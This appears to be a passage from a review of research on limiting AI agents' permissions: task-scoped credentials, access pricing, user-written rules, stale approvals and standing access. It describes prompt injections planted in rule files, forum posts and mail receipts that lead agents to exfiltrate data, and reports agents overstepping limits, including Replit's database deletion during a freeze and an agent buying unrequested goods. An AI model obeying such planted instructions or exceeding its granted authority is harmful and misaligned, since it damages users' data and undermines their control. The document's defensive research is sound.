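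The classifier has to be trustworthy, which Noyan calls the strongest assumption in the design. If an attacker can alter the task description, the classifier will grant whatever the altered description appears to need. An employee could unknowingly let an attacker do this by pasting a customer's email into her request. The role ceiling would still apply, but it leaves 72% of the weighted access in place. Every request in the test was legitimate, so the results don't show how the system would perform under attack.

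The permission to read the database covers harmless and sensitive records alike, and it accounted for 34% of the weighted excess. A better classifier wouldn't solve this problem, so Noyan recommends splitting the permission by sensitivity before doing more work on the classifier.

### Testing a permission by taking it away

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a task needs a permission by running the task without it. The system checks the rule files that coding agents read at the start of a project, such as `AGENTS.md`. An attacker can add their own instructions to these files.

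In one example, a developer asks for a function to be renamed, and a rule file includes an instruction to upload an archive to an outside server first. The upload needs three permissions: to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server. Aletheia runs the task in a sandbox with all three, then runs it again from the same starting point without one of them. If the code passes the same tests both times, the task didn't need that permission, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious.

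In a benchmark of such attacks, Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files and three of 85 harmless ones. A check took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. The tests must be independent of the rule file, because otherwise an attacker could make the upload part of what counts as success.

This works for code because programmers can write tests for it and run the program repeatedly without affecting anyone. Few people have an automated test for whether an email to an auditor is good, and sending her several trial versions would be impractical. A permission that one task doesn't need may also be essential to the next. The method is therefore better suited to vetting a rule file than to granting access for each job.

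### Checking calls and holding credentials

Noyan's design enforces the limit when it issues credentials. Surapani and colleagues argue for authorizing each tool call separately instead of relying on a broad grant at the start. Progent, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, checks each call against a policy and requires approval to widen the policy. Its rules can cover the details of a call, so a policy could allow email only to the auditor, a restriction that Noyan's 15 permissions can't express.

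MiniScope puts an intermediary between the agent and the service. The intermediary holds the reusable credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf for the session. The agent never has the credentials, so it can't save them in a memory file or send them to a stranger.

SUDP, also in Zhou and Zhang's survey, ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation. A custodian holds the credential and carries out only the operation that matches that description. The translator's approval would cover the €800 invoice to her publisher but not a later invoice to someone else.

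Such an intermediary can control only the credentials it holds, so it wouldn't have stopped PocketOS's agent from using the token it found in a file.

### Showing the agent what access costs

An agent can also hold more access than it needs because of the tools it picks. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study in which Yang and colleagues tested 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. Parkinson and colleagues observe that agents' tools rarely give the model a way to compare how much access each option requires.

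They propose putting a price on access. An agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. A separate program, the issuer, provides the credentials and charges for them by the minute from a budget that refills over time. Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

*w* / (1 − φ).

Here *w* is the total weight of the borrowed permissions, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The symbol φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. The combination has three parts, which are untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. The price is 1.5 times the basic price when one part is present and three times when two are. The issuer never grants a permission that would add the third.

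In a simulated example, an agent has to fix a program that fails to build. It borrows read access for six minutes to find the fault, then adds write access for another six minutes, at a total cost of 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units and given the agent write access for more than three times as long.

In a second example, the agent reads a public discussion containing a hidden instruction to publish its user's private code. The issuer denies permission to publish because the session already contains untrusted text and private data. It would still refuse after the agent's access to the private code ended, since the agent might retain what it had read. By the end, however, the agent has gained access to eight private repositories. The rule also blocks legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public project, unless the owner approves an exception.

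These examples illustrate the design but aren't evidence that it works. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to make the behaviour visible, and they leave open whether real models would use access sparingly. They propose testing this by comparing agents that see the costs with agents that don't. The issuer's refusals would work whether or not the model cooperated, but only if every credential within the agent's reach went through the issuer.

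### What people do with rules written in advance

When a task-scoped system withholds access that a task needs, someone usually has to decide whether to grant it. People can also write rules for these decisions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether writing rules protects people better than reviewing actions as they come up.

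In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were needed for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass.

One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

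| | Approved every action | Automated review first | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. The 14.5-point gap with automated review wasn't statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

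The rules protected people poorly mainly because most of them, 114 of 140, were set to "ask", which left the decision to the participant each time. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. "Never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered.

It isn't clear why this group approved so much when prompted. Anyone who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts about it, so the people who were prompted were probably more permissive to begin with. That can't explain why the group blocked less overall, since actions stopped by "never" rules count as blocked. Participants may have felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this.

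Approving an action beyond the original task isn't always a mistake, because a user may change her mind about the task. All 31 participants in this group who were asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm the flight said yes. None of them risked real money or messages. Yan also assigned some late recruits to the rules group only, so the groups weren't fully random. The study is therefore better evidence about how people use such rules than about how much harm would follow.

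Rules written in advance limit an agent only if people are willing to make them firm, and a firm rule for a whole category can block actions the user wants. "Never spend money" would also have blocked the airport ride. Ten of the 16 "never" rules covered private information, the one category that none of the day's tasks required, so those rules blocked nothing the participants needed. A task-scoped system could make firm refusals more practical by barring access to private messages during a travel booking without barring it permanently. But if the system asks the user to approve every missing permission, the outcome again depends on how she responds.

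Better prompts might help. In Parkinson and colleagues' second example, the issuer combines the requests that exceed the budget into one question about 22 private repositories. The agent was supposed to be summarising a public discussion, so an owner should spot the problem more easily from that one question than from 22 separate prompts, but the researchers haven't tested this with people.

Software also has to recognise which tools a rule covers. Yan used fixed categories in the study, but separately tested a language model that assigned tools to categories from their descriptions. With a simulated "never" rule, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have. Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

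### The Singapore Consensus: who should do what

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies and government safety institutes. Its companion report on agents makes least privilege the first of ten principles. In this version of the principle, the limits should change as the task does, and any increase should need explicit authorisation. The report divides the work as follows:

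- *Agent developers* should tie permissions to the current task instead of to the agent's lasting identity and decide which actions are out of bounds. They should also build in checks before each tool runs and limits on how often the agent can call tools.
- *Deployers*, meaning operators, should adapt these limits to their own setting and decide which actions need fresh authorisation. They should also make sure the agent doesn't have excessive access to the computer it runs on.
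- *Cloud platforms* should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

Whoever controls the product is responsible for enforcing the isolation. The principle isn't binding, and it's demanding for some operators. A company can assign its part to a security team, but an individual who installs OpenClaw has to do that part herself.

The list includes no duties for the services that agents connect to, such as Google Calendar or Railway, although the scopes those services offer limit how narrow a credential can be.

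## How the cases compare, and how authority widens

Grants to agents differ most in how they end and in whether software enforces their limits.

| Channel | Who grants it | Unit of scope | Usual expiry | Ceiling | How to revoke it | Enforced or only stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell access (Claude Code) | The developer, within Anthropic's defaults | A pattern of command text | None for saved rules | The developer's own account | Delete the rule | Enforced for fixed rules and the sandbox; a model's judgment in auto mode |
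| Connected account (MCP) | The user or an administrator | A named scope | Short for access tokens, often none for refresh tokens | The user's rights at the service | Cancel the token at the authorization server | Enforced by the server |
| Cloud role | An administrator or a set-up tool | An operation on a resource | None; session credentials renew | Optional boundaries | Edit the policy or delete the role | Enforced by the cloud provider |
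| Production database (Replit, July 2025) | The platform, by default | The whole database | None | None | Change the password, which Replit managed | Stated; the freeze was a chat message |
| Supplier's token (Drift) | The customer's administrator | Whatever the connected account can reach | Often none | That account's permissions | Cancel it at Salesforce or through the supplier | Enforced by Salesforce |
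| Payment mandate (AP2) | The shopper | Listed goods and shops | A date in the mandate | A maximum amount | Use the agent maker's controls or wait for expiry | Enforced by the shop and the wallet |
| Operating budget (Project Vend) | The owner of the business | A goal and a sum of money | When the money runs out | The balance, unless the owner adds to it | Withdraw the card or account | Enforced for payments, stated for promises |
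| Memory note (OpenClaw) | The agent, from its owner's remarks | A sentence | None | The access the agent already has | Delete the line and any copies | Stated |
| Task-scoped credential | A classifier, within a role's list | The permissions one task needs | The end of the task | The role's list | The credential service withdraws it | Enforced by the credential service |

Only payment mandates and task-scoped credentials normally expire when the job ends, and both are still mostly being tested. The grants that agents already depend on, such as shell rules, refresh tokens and cloud roles, last until somebody removes them.

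A limit enforced by software can work perfectly and still allow far more than the task requires. Salesforce accepted the thieves' requests because Drift's tokens were valid and covered the records. A limit that is only stated can fail when it's needed, as Lemkin's freeze did.

### Payments and shell access

A payment has an amount, so software can compare it with a limit and add it to earlier payments. The buyer often has a deadline too. Amount and time are therefore natural limits on a purchase, though somebody still has to keep the running total.

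Shell access has no obvious unit for adding up a renamed file and a deleted folder, and a cap of fifty commands a day would offer little protection when one command can erase a disk. It has no natural deadline either, because the developer will be working on the same project tomorrow. She has to limit what the shell can reach, using a sandbox, a separate machine or a narrower account. Parkinson and colleagues try to supply the missing unit with a scheme that charges agents for access, but somebody has to invent the weights.

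Money is easier to count than most of what an agent can do, but it is an incomplete measure of authority, as the unpaid promises in Project Vend showed.

### Growth without a decision

Sometimes an operator deliberately widens an agent's authority, wisely or not, as when an OpenClaw owner checks her agent's posts for a month and then lets it publish without review. An agent can also exceed the authority it was given by doing something its user has ruled out, as Replit's agent did during the freeze.

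*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates that second problem from the gradual spread of permissions. It classifies 695 incidents from two public databases that rely largely on press reports. In 261, an agent went beyond what its user understood she had delegated in the current task. In 44, permissions or decisions delegated for one purpose extended into other activities. The categories can overlap, and the counts depend on what reporters covered. A journalist could write immediately about OpenAI's Operator agent buying a dozen eggs he had only asked it to find, but a token that should have expired usually gets reported only after a theft.

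An agent that exceeds the authority it was granted may do so consistently. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on tasks where a model crossed a boundary at least once in four runs, it did so in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. Firmer enforcement is a sensible response, but it helps much less when authority has grown without anyone deciding to enlarge it, because the software then correctly allows the action.

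| How authority grows | Case | The decision somebody made | What the agent has afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approval becomes a rule | Claude Code | To stop prompts for `python` commands | Freedom to run almost anything without asking |
| The agent inherits from a host account | Kiro | To give an engineer a role | The engineer's permissions |
| Scopes accumulate | MCP step-up authorization | To let an assistant remove three drafts | Permission to delete files during later tasks |
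| A grant doesn't expire | Drift | To connect a chat tool | Access for as long as the token works |
| Tools or files change under an approval | An MCP file server | To let an assistant save a summary | A new tool that sends files outside |
| Separate grants combine | PocketOS | To let an agent read files, and to create a token for domain names | The ability to delete the production database |
| Memory generalises an approval | OpenClaw | To send one invoice | A note that seems to permit every invoice |
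| A default changes | Claude Code's auto mode | To keep using the product | A classifier's approval in place of a person's |

Saved rules, memory notes and changed defaults let the agent stop asking before it uses access it already has. Inheritance, accumulated scopes, new tools and combined grants extend what it can reach. A grant that doesn't expire can become excessive without growing, because it is no longer needed.

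Wang and colleagues argue that Kiro inherited the engineer's place in Amazon's approval process as well as the engineer's access. A rule that requires two people offers less protection if a program can act with one person's standing.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the harmful use of combined grants "semantic privilege escalation". The survey describes it as an attack, but an agent could make the same sequence of authorised calls while trying to finish an ordinary task.

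A new default can tighten controls, as auto mode did for some developers, as well as loosen them. But defaults can change quickly. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called the old default, which asked before every file write and shell command, "purposefully conservative". In August, auto mode replaced it for most subscribers. Anthropic has promised to email enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default, which at least gives them a chance to decide.

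### Permissions that outlast their use

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, use a narrow definition of privilege creep, in which a permission remains usable after the last step that needed it. Their example is an agent that reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message. Each step needs one permission. At every step, they count the permissions the agent holds but doesn't need, so the total is

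Σ |*Aₜ* \ *Pₜ*|,

where *Aₜ* is the set of permissions the agent can use at step *t*, and *Pₜ* is the set that the step requires.

| | Read | Change setting | Send | Total | Left over after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant all three at the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Grant each when needed, withdraw none | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Withdraw each after its step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting permissions only when the agent needs them halves the total, but it doesn't reduce the part left over after use. The same thing happened across twelve simulated workflows, where the average total was 26 with everything granted at the start and 13 with permissions granted on demand, but the leftover part was 13 in both. MCP's step-up procedure should have the same weakness.

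Yu and colleagues also ran a small language model, Qwen2 7B, on a simulated mail task. After the agent had sent an approved message, it received a delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another to an outside address. The agent sent the second message in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. It completed its required steps in every run.

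The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and told the software exactly when each permission stopped being necessary, which a real system would have to estimate. None of the twelve workflows needed the same permission twice, so they didn't test the case where early withdrawal would be most annoying. The simulations therefore help show what expiry could achieve, but they aren't evidence that a company could achieve it.

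*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them as circumstances change or make them expire over time. Revocation can also come too late, after the material has been copied. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft Copilot kept returning cached material from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories that their owners had since made private or deleted.

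### When the approved file stays the same

People usually approve one command or one file, but running it may involve reading many other files. Hossen (2026) studied what happens when those other files change, in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*. In a simple example, a reviewer approves `deploy.yml`, which does little more than run Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from descriptions in text files. One of those descriptions sets the permissions of a cloud role. If someone adds permissions to that description after the review, `deploy.yml` is unchanged, but running it creates a more powerful role.

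Hossen uses the term "authority set" for all the repository files that a run is set up to read. He identified these sets by hand for 20 files in public GitHub repositories, mostly automated build and deployment workflows. The sets ranged from 2 to 44 files, with a median of 5. He then examined up to 500 earlier commits (saved sets of changes) in each repository.

Of 5,251 commits, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set. In 296 of those, or 54.6%, the approved file didn't change. A system that compared only the approved file with its earlier version would have missed all 296. These commits were ordinary development work, with no attacker involved.

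The 54.6% figure is rough. One repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen's uncertainty range is about 36% to 71%. He also searched specifically for files that depend on others, so the sample can't show how often approvals have this problem in general. A changed file doesn't necessarily mean wider permissions either, since a commit that corrected a comment would also count. In the five repositories where the dependent files set permissions, 56 of 102 relevant commits didn't change the approved file, but Hossen didn't count how many broadened the permissions.

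He did show that such an edit could widen authority. On a local copy of one project, adding a few lines to a Terraform file gave a deployed role permission to write to a storage bucket. In another, changing a single number reduced the human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check of the approved file passed both times.

Hossen proposes recording a fingerprint of the whole authority set and asking for approval again when it changes. In these repositories, that would have meant a new request on about one commit in ten, which seems manageable for a deployment. Deciding which files belong in the set is harder. When he asked Codex and Claude Code to do it, 59 of their 62 records covered every necessary file, but two of Claude Code's records for a Terraform deployment omitted all 42 of its Terraform files. Hossen recommends taking the list from the deployment tool or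 a reviewed manifest instead of relying on the agent.

Allow-rules for coding agents are looser than any of the approvals in Hossen's sample, because they record no file and stay in force no matter how often the project changes. Connected tools have had a similar problem. Hossen cites a flaw in Cursor, fixed in 2025, that let someone change an approved MCP configuration without triggering a new approval prompt.

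Tools change often enough for this to matter. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, examined the published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and retired another 22.1%. The average number of tools per server also tended to rise, so an agent could gradually gain tools through the same connection. But many of the modifications only reworded a description, and retiring a tool can reduce an agent's authority.

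Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found slower change in the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers. Over any 30 days, about 11.9% of entries changed in some way. Multiplying up the typical daily rate of 1.47% would suggest three times as many:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 36%.

The calculation assumes that each change affects a different server, but the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of changes, and three quarters of the servers observed at least ten times never changed. The registry holds only a short entry for each server, so a server's tools could still change while its entry stays the same.

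### What two surveys say about why access stays

The widely repeated figure that 92% of organisations don't replace most of their machine credentials every 90 days comes from SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026). SANS, which trains security professionals, seems to have counted everyone except the 8% who replace more than three quarters of them that often. *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) says 59% replace fewer than half, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports that another 15% don't know their rate. If these are all answers to one question, about 18% are left over. They presumably replace between half and three quarters, which is a majority, so the 92% shouldn't include them.

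The 92% figure also doesn't directly measure whether agents have permissions they don't need, since a new key normally gives the same access as the old one.

SANS also found that no single safeguard for agents, such as human approval, audit trails or sandboxing, was in use at more than 40% of organisations. Different organisations may use different safeguards, so the share with at least one could be higher. About 73% were deploying agents or other automation that needs credentials, so if the 40% is a share of all respondents, as many as 55% of those with such systems could be using the most common safeguard.

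More than 500 security professionals, 85% of them in the United States, answered the survey about their own organisations. Sponsors paid for the research, though Greene says they had no part in its design or analysis. According to Infosecurity Magazine, respondents said they left credentials unchanged because they feared breaking the accounts that use them.

Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026) covers standing access more directly. The polling company Censuswide surveyed 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries who were using or piloting AI. Of these, 74% said that standing access for agents and other non-human identities was necessary to meet expectations for uptime, and 73% said it increased risk, so many must have held both views. In addition, 68% said security teams often accepted standing access under operational pressure.

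The survey is less clear about whether respondents had a choice. Although 59% said they lacked a viable alternative, only 15% named this as the biggest barrier to reducing standing access. More chose performance or reliability (25%) or the business's expectations for speed (18%). Some respondents may have had an alternative but considered it too slow or unreliable. Just-in-time access was the usual method for 17% of respondents, compared with 35% for long-lived credentials.

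Delinea's announcement, *Delinea Report Finds 90% of Organizations Pressure Security Teams* (Ordman, 2026), presents just-in-time access, which the company sells, as the way forward. The finding that most companies have no good alternative to standing access suits Delinea because it offers one. But the finding that 74% consider standing access necessary is less convenient for the company, so marketing doesn't fully explain the survey's results.

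### The case for standing access

Reliability is a better argument than it may sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an invoice agent handles 200 invoices a day and a credential service fails once in every thousand requests. If the agent needs one credential per invoice, a job fails about every five days. If it needs a new credential for each of ten steps, the chance of failure per invoice is

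1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1%,

or about two invoices a day. Retrying would rescue many of these, but a longer outage would stop all the work. An agent with standing access has fewer moments at which this can happen.

Narrow access also takes time to set up and can leave out something the task needs, as it did in nearly a quarter of Noyan's tests. In Delinea's survey, 34% said that misconfigured identities and friction from access controls had delayed releases or AI projects. A small company may reasonably decide that an hour is better spent testing backups than removing permissions.

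If a person must approve each renewal, she also gets more requests, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests increased. A standing grant that someone has considered carefully once may protect her better than fifty prompts she barely reads.

Some people who want to end standing access accept that most companies can't do it soon. Gerald Auger, who runs the security training company Simply Cyber and contributed to Delinea's report, thinks temporary credentials are currently practical for organisations such as financial firms that have a team for managing identities. At other organisations, he expects that "standing access is going to be the norm" and would count a complete list of that access as a success.

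These arguments support lasting access much more than broad access. Once someone has set its permissions correctly, the invoice agent can keep its narrow role permanently without becoming less reliable. Broad access is easier to justify for an agent whose work nobody can predict, such as one that builds software in a disposable environment. The argument is weaker near production data, where a mistake does more harm.

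Standing access also gets harder to remove over time. As more programs use an old credential, fewer people know what would break without it, so people leave it alone. The fear that SANS found comes partly from leaving credentials in place for so long.

### No study follows the same agents over time

No published study appears to have followed a group of deployed agents and recorded how their permissions changed. It is therefore unknown how fast authority widens in practice, or how much of that widening somebody chose. Surveys collect opinions at one moment, Yu and colleagues simulated their workflows, and Bharti followed catalogue entries for 89 days without observing what any agent could do.

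Configuration files are a possible starting point for studying how agents' authority widens. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) collects these files and information about when projects adopted them. But Madatha found that only about 10% of agent configuration files had six or more commits, so most have little history to study. Saved approvals, tokens and memory notes are usually stored outside these files.

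*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a way to collect that missing information. Because an agent's authority is spread over prompts, tool lists, API scopes, memory settings, deployment policies and human approvals, the paper suggests keeping one versioned record of them all. A researcher could compare these records each month with the permissions each agent used, and ask who approved each increase. The records would also show how often authority shrinks, which incident reports are unlikely to do.
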